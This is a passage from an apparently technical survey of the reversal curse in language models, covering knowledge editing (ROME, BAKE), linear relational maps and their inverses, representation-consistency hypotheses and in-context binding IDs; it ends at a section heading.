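Here $C$ estimates the covariance of existing keys, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on them. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added matrix has rank one, so its SVD has a single term. That term's input direction comes from the Eiffel Tower's key, and its output direction is the change needed to produce the new location.

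A prompt about Rome supplies a different key, $k$. The edit changes the output for $k$ by the fraction

$$\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

of the change it makes for the Eiffel Tower. If the two keys barely overlap in this sense, the edit does almost nothing. Even with some overlap, it would add information about being in Rome, which isn't what the model needs to name the tower.

The behaviour of edited GPT models fits this calculation. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model asked how to get to the tower gives directions past the Colosseum. But it completes "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and still completes the same sentence about Paris with "Eiffel Tower".

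The completion about Rome reveals little about how models normally store facts, because ROME wrote the new fact in only one direction. The completion about Paris is more informative because the model learned the original fact through ordinary training, and the reverse query still retrieves it after the edit has replaced the forward answer. Reverse recall therefore doesn't seem to depend on the entry that ROME changed. However, these are single completions, and measuring how often this happens would require a larger test.

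Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called BAKE to test edits in both directions. Its main part contains 4,694 false edits for relations whose reverse query has only one right answer. For example, one edit makes Paris the capital of England. The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and a yes/no question asks whether the capital of England is Paris. The model succeeds on the reverse question if it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "London". The team kept only edits for which the unedited model gave the old answer the higher probability, so the scores on both kinds of question start at zero.

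After ROME edited LLaMA-2 (7B), the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 99.70% of forward prompts but only 0.26% of reverse questions. The editing methods left the average probability of the new reverse answer unchanged or lowered it, so the low reverse score can't generally be explained by new answers becoming more likely but still falling short of the old ones.

A higher reverse score doesn't always indicate a better edit. KN, a method that changes selected neurons, reached 12.70% on the reverse questions but only 46.57% on the forward prompts. It lowered the probability of the old reverse answer more than that of the new one, which narrowed the gap between them even though both fell.

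Ma and colleagues then modified ROME's search for $v_*$. Their version, BIRD, also moves the sum of the subject and relation representations towards the new attribute's representation, and the sum of the attribute and inverse relation representations towards the subject's. On LLaMA-2, this raised the reverse score only from 0.26% to 0.28%. BIRD still attaches the value to the subject's key, so by the calculation above, a prompt that mentions only England retrieves little of it. Edits can carry over to the reverse query, as they do in a small model of family relations discussed in a later section.

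On the yes/no questions, LLaMA-2 edited with ROME answered 40.78% correctly, far more than on the reverse questions. These prompts contain both "England" and "Paris". When the model processes "Paris", the edited key can add information about England, which attention can compare with the "England" earlier in the question, so the forward entry could be enough to answer correctly. A general shift towards "yes" would also raise the score, because success only requires "yes" to become more likely than "no".

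### Recall and recognition

Multiple-choice questions also put both names in the prompt. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested each fact with an open question and a four-option multiple-choice question. The table gives the range of scores across the six models when the question contained the description and asked for the name. Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice.

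| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

In the first row, the models were tested in the reverse of the training order. They could almost never produce the name, but they often recognised it. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand that A and B are equivalent. They think the reversal curse is more likely a problem of backward recall.

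However, a one-way memory can pass the same test. Let $p$ be the vector for the description and $f_1$ to $f_4$ the vectors for the four names, and suppose that $W$ maps each name to its own description. The model can calculate

$$p^TWf_i$$

for each name and choose the highest score. This takes a forward lookup for every option and a comparison with the description already in the question. The open question offers no names to look up, so the same memory fails. Success on multiple choice is therefore evidence that the model has linked the two names, but it doesn't distinguish a shared store from a forward entry.

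The second row of the table is harder to reconcile with a shared store. The models' answers to the open questions show that they had learned to get from the description to the name, yet they performed close to chance when they had to choose the right name from a list of options. They did no better when the question gave the name and asked for the description. Training had paired each name with its description in both groups of facts, so co-occurrence doesn't explain the difference either.

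Storing facts in only one direction wouldn't by itself explain this failure, since the model could recall the name from the description and then pick the matching option. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to models' bias toward starting from the names in such questions and trying to recall something about each. This works if the name came first in training, but if the description came first, the model recalls nothing useful from the names.

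To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Even for description-first facts with the description in the question, 70.5% to 89.0% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him as the answer. Because what a model writes may not match its internal computation, they also combined attention weights with gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the answer. In two models that answered questions about real celebrities, names had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

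The bias was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of three left the multiple-choice scores near chance. Adding multiple-choice examples about other invented people helped only with questions about those people.

Larger and newer models show a much smaller gap in recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the entity that comes second in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse questions asked for the one that comes first. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the second entity after reading the passage up to that point. Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions.

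The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the models were given multiple-choice options. Nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only at recalling it. In their paper's title, "empty shelves" refers to facts a model never stored, and "lost keys" to facts it stored but can't retrieve.

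The forward-lookup explanation applies here too, because the options supply the names. The definition of an encoded fact also covers only one direction, since the passage ends just before the second entity. A fact can therefore count as encoded even if the model has not stored a route from the second entity to the first. In that case, a wrong answer to the reverse question would reflect missing storage in that direction.

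GPT-5's nine-point gap also does not measure how well a model reverses a fact that appears in only one order in its training text. The order in one Wikipedia passage defines the direction, but the training text may contain the same fact in the opposite order elsewhere. Some of the 74% may therefore come from facts the model learned in both orders. The two questions also have different answers, and one may be harder than the other for reasons unrelated to order.

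When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, it gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from nine points to two. They argue that reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it has already encoded. In models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall without it, but far fewer of the others. These results are consistent with a shared store, but also with a search through forward entries. A model that can't name the band that first played at a club might think of several bands and recall where each first played. Such a search would also work best for encoded facts.

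### Word order and inverse relations

To answer a reverse query, a model usually has to use the names in the opposite order, and it may also have to understand that "son of" is the inverse of "father of". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these two requirements by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. The text stated each relation both ways for most families, but gave only one statement, such as "A is the father of B", for the test families.

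Suppose a model is trained on "A is the father of B." The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, with A in the prompt and B as the answer. "Who is the father of B?" uses the trained relation but reverses the order. The models did far worse on the second question, which suggests that their difficulty came from the reversed order rather than the inverse relation. With suitable training, accuracy on inverse questions in the trained order exceeded 95%.

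Symmetric relations such as "friend of" provide a check because reversing them doesn't require a different relation. Zhu and colleagues found about the same accuracy for symmetric and inverse relations when the question kept the trained order, and a similar drop for both when the question reversed it. They conclude that the reversal curse comes mainly from the order of the text.

Their models could also apply inverse relations to new names in the prompt. After training on 10,000 families, they completed "A is the father of B. B is the son of" correctly in 95% of cases, although Zhu and colleagues caution that simple matching could solve some of these prompts. With more families, accuracy on these prompts held steady or improved, while recall of the test families' facts declined, even in the trained order, to below 5% at 200,000 families. Knowing the rule for inverse relations is thus separate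 from being able to recall a particular fact from the weights.

The training text contained thousands of families with relations stated both ways, so the models had more opportunity than those of Berglund and colleagues to learn symmetric storage. But both statements about a pair appeared in the same paragraph. The models could predict the second by copying names from the first, so training put little pressure on them to store the reverse in their weights. A different arrangement of the text might still produce symmetric storage.

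For facts about people's jobs, the training text used both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and accuracy was nearly the same both ways. Two separately learned entries would also produce this symmetry in answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, which fills in masked words without a fixed left-to-right order. It had almost the same accuracy in both directions on family facts stated in only one order, although they treat this result as qualitative because their method for training such models was still immature. The experiments with autoregressive models are also limited because the text came from templates and most results rest on a single training run.

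## Linear maps from subject to attribute, and their inverses

Recall tests can't show whether a model has map symmetry. Testing for it requires a matrix that describes how the model gets from France to Paris. No single weight matrix in a real transformer does this, because many layers take part. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, estimated such a matrix from the model's derivatives.

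### Building the map

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let $s$ be the hidden state at "France" after a middle layer, and let $o$ be the hidden state at "is" after the last layer, from which the model predicts "Paris". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, $o$ is a function of $s$, written $F(s)$. This function covers all the later layers and is far from linear. Near one particular subject $s_0$, however, it is approximately

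$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of $o$ changes when each coordinate of $s$ changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues calculated this approximation for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged the results:

$$W = \text{mean}_i\, J_i, \qquad b = \text{mean}_i\,[F(s_i) - J_i s_i]$$

The linear relational map is then $o \approx \beta Ws + b$. The factor $\beta$ is needed because the Jacobians systematically underestimate how much $o$ changes from one subject to another. For capitals, the real change was about four times the estimate. One likely cause is layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states inside the transformer. The team used $\beta = 2.25$ for every relation in GPT-J.

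A derivative taken at France describes the model's behavior near France, but may not work for Japan. The team therefore scored each map on subjects they had not used to build it. The first score, faithfulness, is the share of these subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token.

The second score, causality, uses the map backwards. To make GPT-J complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet", the team took the output state $o'$ of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and added

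$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to the hidden state for Miles Davis. Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes "guitar".

### Which relations are linear

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, keeping only facts that the model already answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. It was about 84% for capitals and 78% for the sport an athlete plays, but only 44% for people's occupations. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations with the lowest faithfulness mostly had people or companies as attributes. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these attributes may have too many possible values for a model to encode linearly in one layer.

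Causality averaged 81% and faithfulness 59%, so an edit can work even when the map predicts the model's answers poorly. The comparison favours causality because the team chose the layer and the rank of the inverse separately for each relation to maximise the causality score.

The linear map's faithfulness depends considerably on the offset $b$. The offset is the same for every subject, so it can't link France to Paris in particular, but it can make the names of capitals more likely in general. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, removed it and used $Ws$ alone. In GPT-J, this lowered faithfulness from 95% to 90% for relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and from 61% to 40% for encyclopaedic facts and word meanings.

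Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, exchanged parts of two maps in OLMo-3-7B, one for a country's capital and one for its largest city. They used 22 countries where these differ, such as Australia. The capital map gave the right city for 12 of them. Combining its offset with the subject term, $\beta Ws$, from the largest-city map still gave 12 capitals. The opposite exchange gave eight largest cities instead of 12. The offsets alone gave no correct cities.

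In this example, $W$ extracts information about Australia, and the offset largely determines whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney. This complicates the idea of map symmetry. If the matrices for "has capital" and "has largest city" are nearly interchangeable, neither the transpose nor the inverse of $W$ can represent "is the capital of" without an offset suited to the reverse map. However, the evidence comes from only a few countries, and the original map failed on ten of the 22.

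The main aim of Rohweder and colleagues was to predict which relations have faithful maps without using the relation itself. Their "entity lens" takes Jacobians from a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and averages them over other entities of the same type. In one version, the lens for an entity $e$ is

$$\text{mean}_i\,[J_i(s_e - s_i)]$$

The team decoded this vector into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and recorded the rank of the model's answer to each factual query. Across 28 relations, those whose answers ranked higher tended to have more faithful maps (rank correlation 0.74). The correlation rose to 0.78 after the team controlled for how common the answers were and how many subjects shared each attribute. They conclude that a relation is linear mainly when its attribute is salient, meaning that the subject's hidden state readily evokes it without a query.

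In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. A simpler method, which decodes the subject's hidden state directly, did better than the lens in Qwen3 8B, with a correlation of 0.79. This makes it less clear that the lens is the best way to measure salience, though it doesn't contradict the idea of salience itself. The study is also correlational, and the team chose each map's settings using the same subjects on which it reported faithfulness.

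Their scores also show that a highly faithful map need not identify its subject:

| Relation | Mean subjects per attribute | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 63.6 | 95% |
| Landmark's continent | 189.4 | 92% |
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Landmark's country | 9.2 | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
| Person's mother | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company's CEO | 1.0 | 5% |

A map for continents has only a handful of possible outputs, and Rohweder and colleagues found it faithful even though the continent was not very salient. An inverse could identify a single subject only in the three rows with about one subject per attribute. In two of these rows, the forward map almost always fails, so there is little to invert. It does better in the third, capitals, but that score comes from fewer than ten test countries.

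Faithfulness can also be high for trivial reasons, because it compares only the first token of the answer. When the attribute was the university a person attended, OLMo predicted "University" for 54 of 91 people. Two relations whose answers are years initially scored 100% because both the map and the model predicted a space.

Faithfulness correlated positively (0.45) with how often documents that mention the subject also mention the attribute, and negatively (−0.41) with how often documents that mention the attribute also mention the subject. Reversing a relation swaps these two quantities, so a relation with a good forward map might have a poor reverse one. But as Rohweder and colleagues point out, the balance between the two depends on how common each name is, and the frequency of the attribute alone predicted faithfulness better (0.57). None of their 28 relations is the inverse of another,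 so their data don't allow a direct test.

### Inverting the map with a low-rank pseudo-inverse

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverse to find a direction in the subject's hidden state that means "has this attribute". Their examples include cities and the countries they are in, so here Paris is the subject and France the attribute. They built a map from cities to countries in Llama-2-7B, from the hidden state at the city's last token after layer 17 to the state for the country after layer 21. They omitted $\beta$ and solved $o = Ws + b$ for $s$:

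$$s \approx W^{\dagger}(o - b)$$

For France, they applied this to the output states from training prompts whose answer was France, averaged the results and scaled the average to length one. They call the resulting direction a linear relational concept. To classify a new city, they took the dot product of its hidden state with the direction for each country and chose the country with the highest value.

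Averaged over the relations they tested, this method picked the right attribute 81% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the same hidden states reached 73%, and averaging the states of subjects with the attribute gave 70%. They also used the directions to edit the model's answers, subtracting the old attribute's direction from the subject's hidden states and adding the new one's. This made the new answer more likely than the old in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the classifier's directions. In GPT-J, the directions again did better in edits, but their advantage in classification was not statistically significant.

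The method depends on an incomplete inverse. If the SVD of $W$ has singular values $\sigma_i$, input directions $v_i$ and output directions $u_i$, the pseudo-inverse of rank $k$ is

$$W^{\dagger} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i u_i^T$$

A full inverse uses every direction in the hidden state, which has 4,096 dimensions. Chanin and colleagues got the best results with a rank of about 200, which discards more than 95% of the directions.

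Discarding the directions with small singular values helps because the inverse divides by those values. Suppose one singular value is 5, another is 0.01, and the output state contains an error of 0.1 along each of the two corresponding output directions. Some error is inevitable, because the map is only an approximation and $W$ is estimated from a few examples. The inverse turns the first error into 0.02 and the second into 10, which could outweigh everything else in the recovered subject state. Leaving out the second direction loses its information but also removes its error.

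The forward map doesn't have this problem, since it multiplies by the small singular values instead of dividing by them. Hernandez and colleagues observed both effects when they increased the rank. Causality rose up to rank 256 and then fell, while faithfulness stayed stable. The directions discarded at the best rank may therefore still be useful to the model. Small singular values can matter in a forward computation, as they did for the attention heads discussed earlier, even if they are too sensitive to error to invert.

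A transpose would also avoid the division, because it multiplies by $\sigma_i$ where the inverse divides by it. But it would shrink the weaker directions instead of restoring them to their original size. This distortion reduced Spain's vector to a quarter of its length in the four-vector example.

Chanin and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that directions were more accurate when the training examples had a different attribute from the direction. They built each map from a single example and used the maps to find a direction. Accuracy was 31% when the example had the same attribute as the direction, such as a French city for the direction "in France", and 69% when it had a different attribute, such as a German city. They write that they don't yet understand the difference, but suspect that examples with other attributes have a regularising effect, keeping the direction from fitting one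 example too closely.

The algebra suggests a more specific explanation. If the only training example is Paris, with subject state $s_1$ and output state $o_1$, the offset is $b = o_1 - Ws_1$. Inverting the same output state then gives

$$W^{\dagger}(o_1 - b) = W^{\dagger}Ws_1$$

This is the part of Paris's own hidden state that lies in the $k$ retained input directions. It includes things that distinguish Paris from Lyon and contains no contrast with other countries. If the training example is Berlin instead, with states $s_2$ and $o_2$, inverting the output state for France gives

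$$W^{\dagger}(o_1 - o_2) + W^{\dagger}Ws_2$$

The first term now represents the difference between France and Germany, which a classifier needs. Many attributes in the dataset had only one training example, so the simple case was common. No one has tested whether it accounts for the whole gap.

This calculation also shows how a test of map symmetry can mislead. If the researcher has put a subject into the offset, the inverse can seem to recover that subject perfectly.

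### What the inverse recovers

The inverse of a many-to-one map can't tell Monet from Piaf, but it can recover what they have in common. Suppose that their hidden states are

$$s_M = c + m, \qquad s_P = c + p$$

where $c$ represents being born in France, $m$ is specific to Monet and $p$ is specific to Piaf. If a map to the country of birth is to give the same output state for both, it must send the difference $m - p$ to zero. In the simplest case, it sends $m$ and $p$ themselves to zero. The pseudo-inverse then returns $c$ for both people, as long as $c$ lies in the retained directions.

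Real maps may preserve some traces of the individual subject, since two prompts with the same answer rarely end in exactly the same state. But the averaging in a linear relational concept removes most of what the subjects don't share, leaving a description that fits Monet and Piaf equally well. The method depends on this, because its purpose is to recognise people born in France who were not in the training examples.

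A system could still use a shared direction to answer some reverse queries. For "Name someone born in France", it could find correct answers by comparing the direction with every person it represents. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) studies systems that store facts as dot products between vectors, and restates a theorem that bounds the number of dimensions such a system needs. For a single relation in which each person has one country of birth, the theorem implies that three dimensions are enough in principle to give every correct person a positive score and everyone else a negative one. A language model would still need a way to make the comparison, and the scores wouldn't identify which of the correct people a more specific question was about.

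Losing information about the individual subject should be less of a problem for capitals, because only one country has Paris as its capital. But Chanin and colleagues excluded such one-to-one relations. A fair test requires a new subject whose attribute appeared in the training examples, which is impossible when each attribute belongs to only one subject. Their results therefore don't show whether an inverse could get from Paris to France.

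As with the transpose in the toy memory, the model never applies this inverse itself. The researchers compute it and use the result to change a subject's hidden state, and the model then answers another forward query about that subject. A successful edit is good evidence that the map describes part of the forward computation, but no evidence that the model can perform the inverse.

The inverse also starts from the state in which the model predicts "Paris", whereas a reverse query provides the state produced by reading "Paris". A proper test of map symmetry would estimate one map from forward prompts and another from reverse prompts, then check whether the inverse of the first matches the second on new subject-attribute pairs. It would also need a way to translate between the two kinds of state.

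### Subjects that contain their attributes

Linear maps work best if the subject's hidden state already contains the attribute in a form that a matrix can extract. The theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, whose one-layer model kept its facts in the embeddings, shows how little space this requires. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store $R$ relations among $N$ entities with embeddings of

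$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

dimensions. For 4,096 entities and 16 relations, this gives 1,153. Doubling the number of entities adds only 96 dimensions to each embedding, although the embedding table also gets a new row for each new entity, so the storage isn't free.

In the proof, every entity $k$ has a code $v_k$, a list of $6\log_2 N$ entries that are each 1 or −1, chosen so that no two codes are too similar. A subject's embedding stacks the codes of its attributes. If the relations are capital, language and currency, France's embedding is

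$$x_{\text{France}} = (v_{\text{Paris}},\; v_{\text{French}},\; v_{\text{euro}},\; 0)$$

The last coordinate is left free for the number of the relation in the query, which attention writes there by adding the relation's embedding. The MLP, whose weights contain no information about France, then selects the block that matches this relation. For each block, it computes a penalty that is 0 if the block matches and at least 2 otherwise. It reduces the size of every entry in the block by the penalty, stopping at zero. Because every entry has size 1, only the matching block remains nonzero.

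Trained models needed fewer dimensions than the proof allows. With 4,096 entities and 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, which forced the other weights to store the facts, the model needed 512. The errors of models that were too small also fit the theory. With 48 dimensions, 84% of wrong answers were other attributes of the right subject, such as France's language instead of its capital, compared with 0.37% if wrong answers were random.

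For pretrained models, the evidence is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an attribute's row in the output matrix from the subject's hidden state, then tested them on new subjects. On Wikipedia facts that three Llama and Qwen models could recall, the probes gave the right first token for 53% to 55% of subjects at the best layer, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85% for languages people speak but only 30% to 40% for places of birth. Some of the signal was already in the input embeddings, possibly because a name can suggest a nationality or language. The researchers acknowledge that the probe results don't establish that the models use this information.

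The construction is one-sided. France's embedding contains the code for Paris, but Paris as an attribute has only its own code:

$$(v_{\text{Paris}},\; 0,\; 0,\; 0)$$

Nothing in Paris's code points to France. To answer "Paris is the capital of" by the same mechanism, the model would need an embedding for Paris as a subject, with a separate block for "capital of" that contains France's code. The proof treats this as another relation to learn, so giving each of the 16 relations an inverse would raise the bound from 1,153 dimensions to 2,305. An extra block wouldn't be enough to invert a many-to-one relation such as birthplace, because the block has room for only one code and millions of people were born in France. A subject's embedding can therefore contain its attributes' codes even when nothing in those codes identifies the subject, which would produce the reversal curse in a model trained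 only on forward queries.

However, a small change to the construction would let one stored code serve both directions. Suppose that each embedding also begins with the entity's own code, and that the model reuses the embedding table as its output matrix:

$$x_{\text{France}} = (v_{\text{France}},\; v_{\text{Paris}},\; v_{\text{French}},\; v_{\text{euro}})$$

For the forward query, the model moves $v_{\text{Paris}}$ from the capital block to the first block, and the output step finds the entity whose own code matches, which is Paris. For the reverse query, the model starts with Paris's embedding, moves $v_{\text{Paris}}$ from the first block to the capital block, and clears the rest. The output step compares the result with every embedding and scores France highest, because France's capital block contains that code. With a many-to-one relation, all the correct subjects would tie.

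This variant would need to learn how to move codes in both directions, but it wouldn't have to learn each fact twice. The models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained had separate input and output matrices, so they couldn't use this shortcut, and it is unknown whether a model that could use it would learn to do so.

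## One entity as subject and as attribute

The variant construction at the end of the previous section needs Paris to have the same code whether the model reads the name or produces it. Real transformers build one hidden state when they read "Paris" and predict the name from another, and nothing in the architecture forces the two to be similar. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that a mismatch between them is one cause of the reversal curse.

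### Inconsistent and entangled representations

The binding problem, an old question in cognitive science, is how a mind recognises which features belong to which object. Wang and Sun conjecture that the reversal curse is a case of this problem, and they hypothesise two causes. The first is inconsistency, meaning that the model represents Paris differently when reading it than when predicting it. The second is entanglement, meaning that the representations of different entities overlap, so learning about one disturbs the others.

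A small model shows why inconsistency would matter. Let $x_F$ and $x_P$ be the vectors for reading France and Paris, and $y_F$ and $y_P$ the vectors for predicting them. Let the matrix $M$ stand for "has capital" and $N$ for "is the capital of". The model scores the two answers as

$$\text{forward: } y_P^T M x_F \qquad \text{reverse: } y_F^T N x_P$$

Training on the forward query changes $y_P$, $M$ and $x_F$. The reverse score doesn't change, because it depends on $y_F$, $N$ and $x_P$. If each entity instead has a single vector, $z_F$ or $z_P$, as both subject and attribute, the scores become $z_P^T M z_F$ and $z_F^T N z_P$, which are equal if $N = M^T$. A model that had learned $N = M^T$ from countries described in both orders could then answer the reverse query about France after seeing only the forward one.

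Reusing the embedding table as the output matrix ties the input and output vectors of single tokens, but it doesn't make subject and attribute encodings symmetric in a full transformer. A name like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" spans several tokens and has no row of its own in the table. The model builds a state for the name at "Pfeiffer" when reading it, but has to start with "Mary" when producing it.

Entanglement can be illustrated in the same way. Suppose a matrix $W$ turns the input vector $x$ of a name into the model's representation of it, $Wx$. A training step that moves Paris's representation by a small vector $g$ adds $g x_P^T$ to $W$, if $x_P$ has length one. It also moves Lyon's representation by

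$$g\,(x_P^T x_L)$$

With a dot product of 0.8, Lyon moves 80% as far as Paris in the same direction. Later training steps can correct the damage to forward recall, because training penalizes the model when it gets a forward fact wrong. If a fact occurs in only one order, training provides no such correction for the reverse.

Wang and Sun tested a remedy based on a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model encodes the given and missing parts of an example as vectors and learns to predict the missing part's vector from the given part's, instead of predicting the next token. If the same encoder produces both vectors, France has one representation whether it is given or missing, as in the toy model with $z_F$. They report that their design is the first to break the reversal curse without special data augmentation or non-causal masking. Adding memory layers that keep the representations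 of different concepts separate improved generalisation further, which fits the entanglement hypothesis.

The restriction on data and masking matters because a model trained on reversed text may learn each fact twice, once in each direction. A model that succeeds without such training must have derived the reverse fact from the forward one by some general rule.

The success of a JEPA model doesn't establish why GPT-3 or Llama fails at reversal, because changing the training objective changes much more than the consistency of representations. A more direct test would measure whether a single ordinary model reverses facts better for entities whose reading and predicting states are more alike. The distances between forward and reverse states in a later section come closer to this. The JEPA result may also conflict with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, which concludes from experiments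 with masked training that reverse accuracy requires a training signal that makes the source entity a prediction target. If the JEPA model reverses facts without such a signal, the requirement applies to token-prediction objectives rather than to reversal in general.

### Binding vectors for facts in the prompt

The same language models have little trouble with reversal when the fact is in the prompt. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) investigated how models keep such facts apart. Its main task used short texts, such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. The model could not have learned where this Alice lives during training, so the link between her and France has to be in the hidden states. Here the person is the subject and the country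 is the attribute.

To test whether the state at "France" contains "Alice", Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA-30b on two texts and transplanted hidden states from one to the other. Suppose the second text begins by saying that Carol lives in the capital of Italy. The researchers replaced the states at "France" in every layer with those at "Italy", and froze the other states in the text so that the change could not spread through them. The model then favoured Rome when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. If the state at "Italy" had contained "Carol", the model should not have used it to answer a question about Alice. When they transplanted Carol's states as well, the model favoured Rome when asked about Carol, but gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities when asked about Alice.

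The model must therefore have some way to mark that Alice belongs with France and Carol with Italy. Feng and Steinhardt tested whether it uses position in the text. The LLaMA and Pythia models apply position information inside each attention layer instead of adding it to the hidden state, so an experimenter can change a state's apparent position without changing the state itself. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country appeared later, regardless of whose it was.

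They concluded that each state carries a label for its pair, which they call a binding ID, and proposed that the model simply adds it as a vector:

$$\text{name } e \text{ in pair } k:\; f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{country } a \text{ in pair } k:\; f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ can't be observed directly, but their differences across pairs can be estimated. If the pairs are numbered from zero, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ is the average, over many texts, of the second country's state minus the first's, because the contributions of particular countries cancel. The team estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels without changing the countries themselves. They did the same with the names.

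| Labels exchanged | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

An answer counts as correct if it matches the original text, and the scores account for the model's general preference for some answers over others. With two people, a model that had only lost the link between person and city would score about 50%, so scores near zero mean that it consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of labels matched them up again and restored the correct answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

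### Alike or merely matched

To explore the geometry of the labels, Feng and Steinhardt used texts with three pairs to obtain two difference vectors for the names and two for the countries, which gave them a plane of possible labels. They then tested LLaMA-13b on texts with two pairs. They gave both pairs the same label, which reduced the model to guessing, and added a different combination of the difference vectors to each pair. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new labels were close together and became consistently high when they were far apart. This held even for combinations well outside the region between the labels that the model itself had produced. The model can therefore use many points in this binding subspace as labels, rather than only a short fixed list, provided that the points are far enough apart to distinguish.

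Whether the label on Alice resembles the label on France is a separate matter, and the experiments don't measure it. In fact, the formula leaves the two vectors partly undefined. For any vector $c$,

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) = [f_E(e) - c] + [b_E(k) + c]$$

so we could shift all the name labels by the same amount and predict exactly the same hidden states. Comparing $b_E(0)$ with $b_A(0)$ would be meaningless. The comparison would have to be between $b_E(1) - b_E(0)$ and $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, and Feng and Steinhardt report no similarity between these.

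Nor does the model need the vectors to be alike. An attention head scores a pair of states by multiplying one by a matrix and taking the dot product with the other. A matrix such as

$$\sum_k b_E(k)\, b_A(k)^T$$

can match each name label to its partner even if the two are perpendicular, like a key and a lock of quite different shapes. Matching is all that the main experiment establishes.

A transfer experiment gives an indirect hint that the labels are also somewhat alike. Feng and Steinhardt relabelled three people and three countries using difference vectors from other tasks. Vectors from the original task gave 88% accuracy, those from a task about people's favourite foods gave 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with about 30% for zero or random vectors. The shapes task used sentences like "The square is green" and asked which shape was green, so the item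 in the question came second in the sentence. In the country task, the question mentioned the person, who came first. The transfer therefore put labels from second-mentioned items on first-mentioned ones, and the reverse. The model can't have assigned the labels according to which item would appear in the question, because the causal mask prevents the states in the text from depending on a later question. The simplest explanation is that labels for first and second items overlap enough to be partly interchangeable. Swapping the name and country differences within a single task would test this directly.

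Another experiment used the labels in both directions. The texts had the form "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." The model was given the name and had to supply the hobby, or the reverse. With three kinds of item, there were six ways to choose which stayed fixed, which the question contained and which the model had to supply. In all six, the unmodified model answered perfectly, exchanging one set of labels reduced accuracy to 3% or less, and exchanging both sets restored it to at least 99%. Because the text comes before the question, its hidden states are the same whichever question follows, so one set of states supports both the forward and the reverse query. The answer symmetry here is therefore based on a shared record, which none of the recall tests on facts in the weights could establish.

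Models can also bind without labels. In a multiple-choice format with the options listed before the question, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", the instruction-tuned model tulu-13b stored the letter directly in the states at the end of the option. Replacing only those states with the ones from a text with the letters swapped changed nearly all its answers, even though the tokens at those positions were identical in both texts.

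### A grid of entities and relations

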